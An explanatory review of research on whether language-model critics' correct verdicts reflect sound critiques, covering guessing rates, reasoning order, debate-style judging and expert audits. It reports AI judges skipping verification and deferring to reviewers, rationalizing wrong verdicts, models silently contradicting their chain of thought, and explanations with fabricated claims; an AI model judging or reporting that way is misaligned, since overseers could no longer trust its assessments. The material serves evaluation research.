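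On a balanced test, a critic's general tendency to reject answers does not change the average of *g* if its unsound critiques are spread evenly over correct and wrong answers. Suppose that 80% of these critiques end in "incorrect". Then *g* is 0.8 on wrong answers and 0.2 on correct ones, so the average is again 0.5. Any other percentage gives the same average.

Giving the critic a reference answer can raise *g* much further. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a rule that compares only the final answer with the reference, ignoring the working, would tell faulty solutions from sound ones with a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. In their experiments, a true reference raised the critics' detection of errors by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong final answers, but did not clearly improve it in solutions with correct ones.

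They also gave seven critics a false reference for physics solutions that contained no errors. The critics rejected many solutions they had accepted with a true reference. In 83% of these cases, the critics blamed a particular step in the working, although only the reference had changed. A critic with a true reference could likewise give the right verdict on a wrong answer while blaming a correct step.

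For open answers, *g* is not always close to zero. Mang and colleagues made a small model answer competition problems without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33–73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without deriving it. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of the answers. But *g* would be well below these percentages, because the correct answer can be among the 64 candidates without being the model's final choice.

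The assumption that a sound critique always earns a right verdict fails when solutions are labelled by their final answers alone, because some reach the correct answer through faulty working. A perfect critic that rejected every solution in which the experts for *ProcessBench* found an error would reject 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers. If half of the solutions had wrong final answers, its verdict accuracy would be only 74%, and the formula would put *q* at 0.48, even though all its critiques were sound. On GSM8K, the same critic would score 98%. Final-answer labels are therefore fairly reliable for school mathematics, which Luo and colleagues used, but much less reliable for olympiad problems.

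If the labels are right, verdict accuracy is still an upper limit on the share of sound critiques, whatever the value of *g*. A critic with 54% accuracy can't have written sound critiques for more than 54% of the answers.

### Why correct answers reveal least

When a critic rejects a wrong answer, a reader can check the reason it gives, but a critic that accepts a correct answer raises no objection to check. Suppose someone solves the razor problem properly and gets 25 cents. One critic works through the free pack, the coupon and the division, then writes "Every step is right. Correct." Another writes the same words without reading the solution. Both critiques count as sound because neither contains a false objection.

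Correctly accepting an answer doesn't show whether a model can find a flaw, and such verdicts make up a large part of most scores. If half of the proofs that Kong and colleagues collected were valid, 72% of Claude Opus 4.8's right verdicts would be acceptances.

Accuracy on wrong answers is more informative, but a critic that rejects everything gets 100%. Its rejections of correct answers show how often it objects without good reason, because any objection that leads to one is a mistake. Suppose a critic rejects 20% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that when it misses the real flaw in a wrong answer, it still rejects the answer 20% of the time for a baseless reason. Then it must have found the flaw in 50% of the wrong answers, because 50% plus a fifth of the remaining 50% is 60%. By this estimate, five out of six of its rejections of wrong answers are sound. The estimate is too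 high if the critic raises more baseless objections to wrong answers than to correct ones, which might happen if wrong answers are also more confusing to read.

### Certifying, counting and ranking

How well verdicts need to track the quality of critiques depends on what they are used for. Someone might use a right verdict to certify a single critique, or use verdict accuracy to estimate how many critiques are sound or to rank critics.

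Certifying a single critique is the most demanding use of the proxy. With a *q* of 0.6 and a *g* of 0.5, knowing that the verdict is right raises the probability that the critique is sound from 60% to 75%, so one in four such critiques would still be unsound. The proxy looks best when the critic is almost always right, but most of the confidence then comes from the critic's record on other answers. At an accuracy of 97%, the formula gives a *q* of 0.94, and a right verdict raises the probability only from 94% to 97%. A wrong verdict is much more informative than a right one, because it shows that the critique is unsound if the label is correct.

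The proxy is useful for estimating how many critiques are sound because, over thousands of verdicts, luck averages out to a steady rate that the formula can subtract. But nobody knows *g* in advance, and it may vary with the critic, the task and the generator. Checking a small sample by hand removes the need for *g*. Suppose a critic judges 80% of 5,000 answers correctly, and a reader examines 100 of the critiques with right verdicts and finds that 75 are sound. The share of sound critiques is then about 80% × 75%, or 60%, give or take seven points. The reader has to repeat the check for each critic and each kind of task, but 100 critiques are enough each time.

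The proxy is most defensible for ranking critics, and Luo and colleagues used it in close to this way when they compared models of different sizes. If *g* is the same for every critic, the critic with the larger share of sound critiques always has the higher expected accuracy. With a *g* of 0.5, a ten-point difference in that share becomes a five-point difference in accuracy. Detecting the smaller difference reliably takes roughly four times as many answers, which is easy to arrange when a program does the scoring. Their finding that small models are poor critics is also fairly safe, because a critic that writes mostly sound critiques can't score close to 50% unless the test's labels are bad or its unsound critiques nearly always lead to the wrong verdict.

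Ranking critics by accuracy can put them in the wrong order when *g* differs between them. A critic with a *q* of 0.5 and a *g* of 0.5 has an accuracy of 75%. One with a *q* of 0.4 and a *g* of 0.65 has an accuracy of 79%, so it ranks higher even though fewer of its critiques are sound.

Evidence from problem solving suggests that ranking models by accuracy is reliable when their scores are far apart and unreliable when they are close. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) used an automatic checker to estimate how often solutions with correct answers contained wrong steps. This rate fell as models' accuracy rose, then levelled off at about 20%. If two models have the same rate, counting only sound solutions lowers both scores by the same proportion and doesn't change their order.

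Small differences in accuracy between leading models can reverse. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% correctly and Kimi-K3 46.9%, but Kimi-K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0% when only correct answers without shortcuts counted. On *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the top five models had nearly perfect scores on final answers and differed mostly in their derivations. Between 0.6% and 14.3% of their correct answers contained arithmetic slips, although models that showed more arithmetic had more chances to make them.

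The gap between strong and weak critics can also nearly disappear when the test supplies the correct answer. In experiments by Yeadon and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% without the correct answer, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B had 52.8%, barely better than guessing. When given the correct answer, Claude Fable 5 rejected 98.8% of the solutions with wrong final answers and Qwen3-32B rejected 96.2%.

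## Whether step-by-step reasoning improves the verdict

A critic can reason step by step before it judges an answer, and it can also read the reasoning that the generator wrote to reach that answer. In the razor problem, a critic might work out that the second pack is free, or it might read the generator's "2 × $4 = $8" and judge whether that step is correct. Both kinds of reasoning help some critics on some tasks and mislead others.

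The critic's own reasoning also provides a test of one assumption behind verdict scoring, that the critique produces the verdict.

### Verdicts with and without reasoning

In early tests, models judged answers more accurately when they reasoned first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 grade answers to math questions. It failed in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, but in 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained critics to answer yes or no, either directly or after a chain of thought. The critics that reasoned first, and averaged their verdicts over several chains, were better at picking out correct solutions.

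Reasoning can also discard useful information. A model that judges directly gives each possible verdict a probability, such as 60% for "correct" and 40% for "incorrect". After a chain of thought, it may put nearly all the probability on one verdict, even if another chain would have led to the opposite one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that reasoning often concentrated the probability in this way and made judges less accurate.

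Laddha and colleagues compared quick and reasoned verdicts from 13 small models. For a quick verdict, the model was instructed to look only at the final answer and could write up to ten tokens (short pieces of text). For a reasoned verdict, it could write up to 8,192. The model had the reference answer in both cases. The table shows the verdict accuracy of six of the models, averaged over all question sets.

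| Critic | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | +22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | −1.6 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 87.2% | −2.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | −3.1 |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy for seven models and lowered it for six. The four models with the most accurate quick verdicts all did worse after reasoning.

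The effect also depended on the task. Eight of the 13 models were more accurate with quick verdicts on math, while eight of the 13 were more accurate with reasoning on general questions, which mostly test common sense. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a set of questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds little on math problems when the critic has a reference answer, because it only has to match a number or symbol. Reasoning may even lower the critic's score, since the labels depend only on the final answer and a critic that rejects a right number for faulty working is marked wrong. However, only the quick prompt included an instruction to ignore everything except the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

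A model has more to work out when it judges without a reference answer. *RTLC — Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (Morandi, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code. The model had to pick the correct answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 64.6% with a plain prompt and 74.0% with a prompt that told it to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in the explanation and simplify it before choosing.

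Some of that gain may come from the prompt's wording. In a pilot with 50 pairs, the teaching prompt beat three others, including "let's think step by step", by 3 to 7 points. That is a difference of only two to four pairs, which is too few to show how much the wording mattered.

Morandi also had the model judge each pair ten times. A majority vote among the ten verdicts scored 77.7%. When the model instead critiqued its ten attempts and then decided, it scored 78.6%, getting three more pairs right. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt therefore came before this critique.

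In these results, step-by-step reasoning helps most when the critic has to work something out, and least when it only has to compare an answer with a reference. It can also make verdicts more repeatable, as Naik and colleagues found for proofs. These results don't show that the reasoning behind a correct verdict is sound.

### Putting the verdict before the critique

A language model writes its output in order, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't have produced that verdict. If critics judge just as well when they give the verdict first, they don't need to write the critique beforehand.

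Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science. The critic judged whether each answer met a list of requirements, one at a time, such as telling the user to go to the hospital. In one version it wrote an explanation before each verdict, in another it wrote one afterwards, and in a third it gave only the verdict.

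The experiment had eight settings, combining two critics, two generators and two subjects. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of them. Critics that gave the verdict first gave credit more often than critics that explained first, both to answers that deserved it and to answers that did not, so part of the effect was a shift towards leniency.

Zhang and colleagues also used the critics' verdicts as rewards for training small models to answer questions. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the advantage was clearest for the weaker critic, Qwen2.5-3B. They suggest that a weak critic may write an inaccurate critique and then base a wrong verdict on it.

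If this explanation is right, a critique written before the verdict does influence it, as the argument for verdict scoring requires. But this influence can make the verdict less accurate, and a critic can often reach the right verdict without writing a critique first.

In seven of the eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when the critic wrote it after the verdict, as judged by another model. This is to be expected, because a critic that has already committed to a verdict only has to justify it. Agreement between the two is therefore poor evidence that the critique led to the verdict. Nor is it evidence that the critique is true, since a false objection can still support the verdict "incorrect".

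The labels behind these results came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models. The results also may not apply to harder tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw in a proof, because checking whether an answer meets a requirement is easier. The other critic, gpt-oss-20b, belongs to a family of models that can reason before replying, so its visible verdict may have followed a hidden critique. Qwen2.5-3B's results are clearer evidence because it has no separate reasoning stage.

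### Checking, guessing and rationalizing

Another way to study the link is to read what critics write before their verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

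In one condition, the judge saw only the task and the answer. In another, it also saw a review by a strong model that agreed or disagreed with the answer. (The study calls the reviewer the critic, but the judge gives the final verdict.)

Claude Opus then read samples of the judges' responses and labeled the reasoning in them. The labels fall into four modes:

- **Verification:** the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code, building a counterexample or solving the problem.
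- **Shortcut:** the judge repeats or relies on what another model wrote, or gives a verdict with no work at all.
- **Frame inheritance:** the judge accepts the generator's account of the problem and checks the answer only against that. For example, it may confirm that a grid follows the generator's rule without asking whether the rule is right.
- **Rationalization:** the judge constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

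The table compares the accuracy of each judge's verdicts with how often its right verdicts came with verification.

| Judge | Task | Verdict accuracy, answer only | Right verdicts with verification, answer only | Verdict accuracy, with review | Right verdicts with verification, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78% | 94% | 89% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Code | 83% | 67% | 82% | 16% |
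| Qwen3-4B | Code | 75% | 61% | 77% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63% | 98% | 80% | 100% |

A serious problem with scoring only verdicts is that the score doesn't show whether the model checked the code. When gpt-oss-20b could read a review, the share of its correct verdicts that came with verification fell from 67% to 16%, but its accuracy hardly changed. It had mostly stopped checking the code and started relying on the reviewer, which was about as accurate as the model was alone. Qwen3-4B changed in the same way.

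Judges can also rank differently on verdict accuracy than on how often they check their verdicts. When judging from the answer alone, gpt-oss-20b was right more often than Qwen3.5-35B on the programming problems, although it checked its correct verdicts much less often. The comparison is imperfect because the two models judged answers from different generators.

Results from the stronger models give more support to verdict scoring, because their right verdicts usually come with a real attempt to check the answer. Qwen3.5-35B and Claude Opus 4.5 verified nearly all of their right verdicts in every condition. The reviewers also showed their own work in 95–100% of the cases where they judged the answer correctly. The researchers did not examine the reviewers' behavior for Qwen3-4B.

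However, a judge can try to check an answer and still critique it poorly. In one case, the judge had to decide whether a program correctly built a tree, a branching structure, to a given specification. It traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, marked a list of properties as satisfied, and accepted the program. The program failed six of its ten tests because it did not properly recognize impossible requests, and none of the judge's checks covered such requests.

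#### How the wrong verdicts arose

False acceptances and false rejections had different causes. When judges accepted wrong answers, it was mostly because they had done too little work of their own. On the puzzles, 89–100% of false acceptances involved frame inheritance. On code, 92–100% of false acceptances by gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B involved shortcuts.

False rejections, by contrast, usually came with an elaborate argument. Claude Opus found rationalization in 67–100% of them. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B was judging a correct program that both the generator and the reviewer had described accurately. The judge claimed that one line would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above it prevents this. It then traced the program twice on the same sample input and got two different outputs, both wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the prompt encouraged the judge to invent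 an error by telling it to construct its own counterexample.

The reviews described 30–75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the condition, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify the verdict.

The labels can't show whether the written reasoning caused the verdict. Claude Opus, which assigned them, saw only the text, and a judge that rationalizes may write the same words as one that makes a mistake and reasons from it to a wrong conclusion. Two contradictory traces suggest that the judge reached its verdict before writing the reasoning, but they don't prove it. The labels also came from one model, and no human checked them. Sampling error could shift most of the percentages in the table for verification by 10 to 13 points, which is too little to explain the fall from 67% to 16%.

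### Correcting an error without mentioning it

A more direct test is to change a model's reasoning and see whether its final output changes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* does this with models that solve problems, by putting an arithmetic mistake at the start of a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted reasoning contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the model continued from it, concluding in its chain of thought that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, however, the model wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that 9 eggs are left, and that she makes $18, which is correct, without mentioning that it had changed the sum.

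Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family silently corrected the mistake on 55–78% of the school math problems and 41–59% of the harder competition problems. They corrected it openly, within the chain of thought, on less than 6% of the school problems. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly on 42.7% of the school problems and silently on 20.1%.

The researchers tried several variations to find out why. The table shows how often the largest DeepSeek-R1 model in the study (32 billion parameters) reached the right answer after a chain of thought that was still wrong.

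| Variation on the school math problems | Silent recovery |
|---|---|
| Original experiment | 74.0% |
| New problems with different numbers and names | 71.6% |
| Chain of thought stopped right after the mistake | 80.1% |
| Question hidden when the model writes its answer | 66.8% |
| Answer has to start "Based on my thinking above" | 62.6% |
| The word "Wait" added after the mistake | 30.3% |

The new problems show that the model was not just remembering published answers. The word "Wait" reduced silent recovery mainly because it led the model to correct the mistake openly.

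The researchers also argue that the model didn't just ignore its chain of thought and solve the problem again, because it still recovered when it couldn't see the question. This is less convincing, because the chain of thought in the egg problem contained the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2, so the model could redo the calculation from those.

The experiment shows that a model's final output need not follow the reasoning before it. A critic, for example, could conclude in its hidden chain of thought that the 75-cent razor price is right, then write a critique that correctly rejects it. The verdict would contradict the chain of thought but might still have come from the visible critique, just as the $18 came directly after correct working in the final answer.

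This probably happens less often with mistakes that models make themselves. Without an inserted error, the models reached a right answer after a wrong chain of thought on at most 1.9% of problems. That figure is low partly because their reasoning was usually right, but even when it was wrong, they recovered at most about 11% of the time. Models can easily correct an inserted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6, but they often can't recognize their own mistakes.

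The researchers then looked for a signal of error detection inside the models. They took the average difference between the models' internal activity when writing final answers after a wrong chain of thought and after a right one. Adding this difference to a model's activity made it about five points better at finding wrong steps in ProcessBench solutions, and subtracting it made the model worse. The signal came from solving problems, so this is some evidence that solving and judging share a mechanism.

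Adding an internal signal to a model doesn't settle whether the critique produces the verdict. In a published example, the model with the added signal gave a different verdict and wrote different reasoning, which included the correction that 9 + 20 is 29, not 30. The signal could therefore have changed the verdict by changing the reasoning. To separate the effects of the signal and the critique, researchers would have to change the written critique while holding the internal signal fixed, or the reverse.

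### Showing the critic the generator's reasoning

Models that reason before answering produce a long chain of thought, which a critic could check for mistakes. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps models judge the answer. Ten models judged answers to factual and mathematical questions, first from the answer alone and then with the generator's chain of thought. Without any reasoning of their own, they replied "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

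The table shows results for 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% were correct. The last four columns are calculated from the published figures, counting "uncertain" as a rejection.

| Critic | Verdict accuracy, answer only | Verdict accuracy, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning | Wrong answers rejected, answer only | Wrong answers rejected, with reasoning |
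|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 84% | 96% | 50% | 14% |
| Llama3-70B | 54.0% | 41.4% | 94% | 94% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 89% | 83% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 91% | 75% | 55% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 91% | 56% | 71% | 92% |

The weaker critics accepted more wrong answers when they could read the generator's reasoning. Qwen3-8B rejected half of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer, but just 14% when it also saw the reasoning. One question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". In its chain of thought, the generator gave a wrong name and a plausible story that the woman was a fan with a connection to the band.

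Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong critics can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. But most of the answers were wrong, so any critic that became more inclined to reject answers would have scored higher. Claude accepted 81 fewer wrong answers and rejected 40 more correct ones. Its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose slightly, from 73% to 76%. The reasoning mostly made Claude more likely to reject answers, and Claude would probably have done worse with it on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

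The instructions may have contributed to this. A critic can reply "uncertain" without having found a mistake, and a chain of thought can show that the generator was guessing. For example, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but its chain of thought included a remark that some sources might give 1957, the expected answer. Such doubts are useful evidence that an answer is wrong, but they also appear in reasoning that leads to correct answers.

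#### More convincing reasoning

The strong critics lost their advantage when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the same kind of factual questions correctly. When the critics saw only its answers, GPT-4o judged 88.0% of them accurately and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 90.0%. When they also saw DeepSeek's reasoning, their accuracy fell to 51.6% and 55.8%. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 12% to 63% for Claude.

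Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when its answer is wrong. They did not test this explanation directly, but the result fits the earlier finding that strong generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. On Natural Questions, reasoning also improved Claude's verdict accuracy only for answers by Qwen3-8B. For answers by the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, its accuracy stayed the same or fell.

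On easy math problems, the same tendency to accept answers can look like better judgment because most answers are correct. Of 500 answers Qwen3-8B gave to GSM8K problems, 94% were correct. When the same model judged these answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it accepted almost everything, including 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning. On a balanced set of 140 answers to competition problems, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9% and that of Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 56.4%.

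Seeing the reasoning may also explain some of models' leniency towards their own work. Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge each answer immediately after writing it, and it accepted 61.4%. As a separate critic, it accepted 61.7% of its answers when it could see the reasoning and 53.7% when it saw only the answers. In this test, having just written the answer made no difference once the model could see the reasoning.

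#### Irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what in the reasoning affected the critics, Tu and colleagues added four true sentences that had nothing to do with the question, including one about the Earth orbiting the Sun every 365 days and one about adults typically having 206 bones. These sentences interrupted the flow of the reasoning. The researchers then made some or all of them false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

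The answers stayed the same throughout, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows the percentage of answers each critic accepted when the extra sentences came at the beginning of the reasoning.

| Critic | Original reasoning | Four true sentences added | One of the four false | All four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
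| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The true sentences had a large effect on every critic except Llama3-8B, although they did not change whether the answer was right. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers after the change, so it must have rejected nearly all of the correct ones. False sentences usually lowered acceptance a little further, but adding more of them did not consistently increase the drop.

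The four true sentences lowered acceptance rates less when they came at the end of the reasoning than at the beginning. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 86.0% with the sentences at the end and 61.0% with them at the beginning, while GPT-4o's fell to 39.2% and 18.4%. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who sees an error at the start and distrusts everything after it.

They attribute the effect of the true sentences to fluency. The critic may also be reacting to strangeness, because a chain of thought that opens with unrelated facts about the planets and the human body suggests that the generator has malfunctioned. Under either explanation, text that a critic reads can change its verdict without giving any evidence about the answer. A critique that the critic writes before its verdict may influence the verdict in the same way, whether or not the critique is sound.

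#### Critics that reason for themselves

The critics in these experiments had to reply immediately. A critic that works through the problem first might resist bad reasoning better. The debate study by Elasky and colleagues partly tests this, because its judges wrote out their reasoning. In one condition, the generator explained and defended its answer to the judge.

The table shows how this affected Claude Opus 4.5 on the grid puzzles. Each figure is a share of all its verdicts.

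| What the judge saw | False acceptances | False rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.0% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| Answer and the generator's defense | 27.7% | 2.5% | 30.3% |
| Answer, defense and a critical exchange with a reviewer | 18.5% | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The generator's defense helped the judge recognize correct answers, but it also led the judge to accept more wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern. In Nusrat's medical physics test, gpt-oss-120b likewise accepted more of both the correct and the wrong calculations when it saw the working. The judge's own reasoning therefore did not stop a persuasive explanation from misleading it.

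The reviewer removed most of the added false acceptances without bringing back the false rejections. Nearly all of this benefit came from its first message, and the rest of the exchange rarely changed a verdict. On the programming problems, the reviewer made little difference to gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, the two judges that tended to repeat a review instead of checking it.

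## Studies that graded both the verdict and the critique

The most direct way to test verdict scoring is to have people read the critiques. Tang and colleagues did this while developing *RealCritic*. They took 100 competition problems with attempted solutions from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique and judge the solutions. Graduate students in scientific subjects then graded the critiques as good or poor, using a correct solution for comparison.

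| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Poor critiques accompanied 32% of the correct verdicts (26.0 out of 81.3). Grading only the verdict would give full marks to 86% of the poor critiques (26.0 out of 30.1).

The table also seems to show that critiques with wrong verdicts were better. The students graded 78% of them as good, compared with 68% of the critiques with right verdicts. But the students applied a different test in each case:

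| Answer | Verdict | The critique is poor if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | It misses the true error |
| Correct | Correct | It claims that a step contains an error |
| Wrong | Correct | It points out an error, contradicting its own verdict |
| Correct | Incorrect | It confirms every step, contradicting its own verdict |

A critique with a wrong verdict therefore counted as good if it supported that verdict. Suppose a critic rejects the correct razor price of 25 cents because "Heather has to pay for both packs". The objection is false, but the critique still counts as good because the objection supports the verdict. The figures of 78% and 68% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which critiques were more accurate.

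If the labels are right, a critique with a wrong verdict can't be sound, so only about 55% of the critiques were sound, although 81% of the verdicts were correct.

These results also give an estimate of *g*, the chance that an unsound critique ends in the right verdict. About 44.7% of the critiques were unsound, and 26.0% of all critiques were unsound but reached the right verdict, so *g* was about 0.58. Assuming a *g* of 0.5 would have put the share of sound critiques at 63%, which is 7 points too high but much closer than the raw accuracy.

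The sample was small. The percentages fit 123 critiques (with counts of 68, 18, 32 and 5) but not 100. If those counts are right, chance alone could put the share of right verdicts with poor critiques between about 23% and 42%, and *g* between about 0.45 and 0.71. The study also used only one critic, from 2024. Some critiques that the students graded as poor may have been sound, because a critic can accept a correct answer while pointing out a real but harmless slip.

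### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

A larger study confirms that critics can write coherent arguments for wrong verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of responses to instructions in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator compared the responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve models then made the same comparisons.

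The researchers tested whether the models' reasons matched their verdicts by showing the reasons to new readers, who had to work out which response the writer preferred without seeing the instruction or the responses. When a model's verdict disagreed with the original annotator's, the readers inferred the model's verdict from 87% of its reasons and the annotator's from 2%. Most of the remaining reasons were unclear.

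The readers were reliable at this task. They recovered the right preference from 99% of the reasons written by people, and two readers of the same model-written reason agreed 92% of the time. This part of the study covered only English, Norwegian and Urdu.

Such convincing reasons help to explain why so many critiques with wrong verdicts passed the students' test in *RealCritic*.

The content of the reasons did differ between right and wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much of the annotator's reason each model's reason implied, using a language model trained to estimate whether one text implies another. On a scale of 0 to 100, this coverage was 36–39 for right verdicts and 21–23 for wrong ones. So a right verdict is some evidence of a better critique, though even then the model's reason left out most of the annotator's.

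Part of this difference may arise simply because two people who both prefer response A will both argue in its favor, so their reasons will overlap more than those of people who disagree. The researchers also did not check the coverage scores against human judgments. When they used the same kind of automatic test to recover verdicts from the models' reasons, the results matched those of the human readers only 72% of the time.

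"Right" in this study also means agreement with one annotator, whose work a second person reviewed. The annotators called 72.4% of truthfulness comparisons and 94.6% of safety comparisons ties, while the models chose ties much less often. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best models all gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In more than half of these cases, the models preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. Some of the models' objections may have been real but too minor to matter to the annotator.

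Asking for reasons did not reliably improve the verdicts. It raised a model's average score by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale when the model judged all five qualities at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when the model judged each quality separately.

### Right rejections for the wrong reasons

A reader has more to check in a rejection than in an acceptance. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) studied use-after-free bugs, where a program keeps using memory after releasing it. They gave four models 64 functions with this kind of bug, along with the repaired versions, and two security experts read the models' explanations.

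The table shows how often each model called a function vulnerable and how often it identified the type of bug. The first column of figures is calculated from the published accuracy.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Vulnerable functions where the model named the right type of bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 46% | 13% |
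| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 38% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66% | 74% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but named the right type of bug in only 16%, less than a quarter of those it flagged. Some of the labels counted as wrong may be defensible, since one mistake can lead to several types of bug. But the models also flagged many of the repaired functions, which suggests that their verdicts were often not based on a specific bug.

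In one example, a program removes an entry from a cache, releases its memory, and then writes the entry's name to a log. The bug is in the last step, because the name is no longer safe to read. A model correctly reported a use-after-free bug, but it claimed that the first step had already released the memory, which matched an outdated comment in the code, so it blamed the wrong line. A programmer who followed its explanation could change that line and leave the bug in place.

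The experts found unverifiable claims in 19–34% of the responses, depending on the model. These detailed results support a lower figure than the paper's abstract, which states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The results also include a figure of 61%, but it measures how many of Claude Sonnet 5's references to outside knowledge, such as previously reported bugs, were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 made such references in 44% of its responses, and the other models in at most 2% of theirs.

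Hu and colleagues also built an automatic checker, which makes a model record each memory operation in a fixed format and compares the record with the code. They report that reasoning flaws were as common when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. Many of the right verdicts were probably lucky, since the models' verdicts were only 46–60% accurate in the expert audit.

#### Errors in the work of AI agents

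Better critics also give poor reasons for some correct rejections. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) studied critics of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents handled customer requests for an online shop or analyzed data by writing code. Critics decided whether each step contained an error and explained why. Three experienced data scientists then graded every step that a critic had flagged.

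| Critic | Steps flagged | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

When the critics flagged a step that contained an error, they gave a poor reason 34% of the time (289 of 844 flags). This is close to the 32% from *RealCritic*, although that figure also includes acceptances.

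More reasoning improved both gpt-oss-120b's verdicts and its critiques. The share of its flags that were unjustified fell from 41% to 16%, and the share of justified flags with a poor reason fell from 41% to 31%.

The graders read the critic's explanation before deciding whether the step contained an error, so a persuasive explanation could have influenced them. They could also see what the agent did next, which the critic could not, so some critiques may have looked worse in hindsight. The graders' agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but all three graded the same work for only 15 of the 225 tasks attempted.

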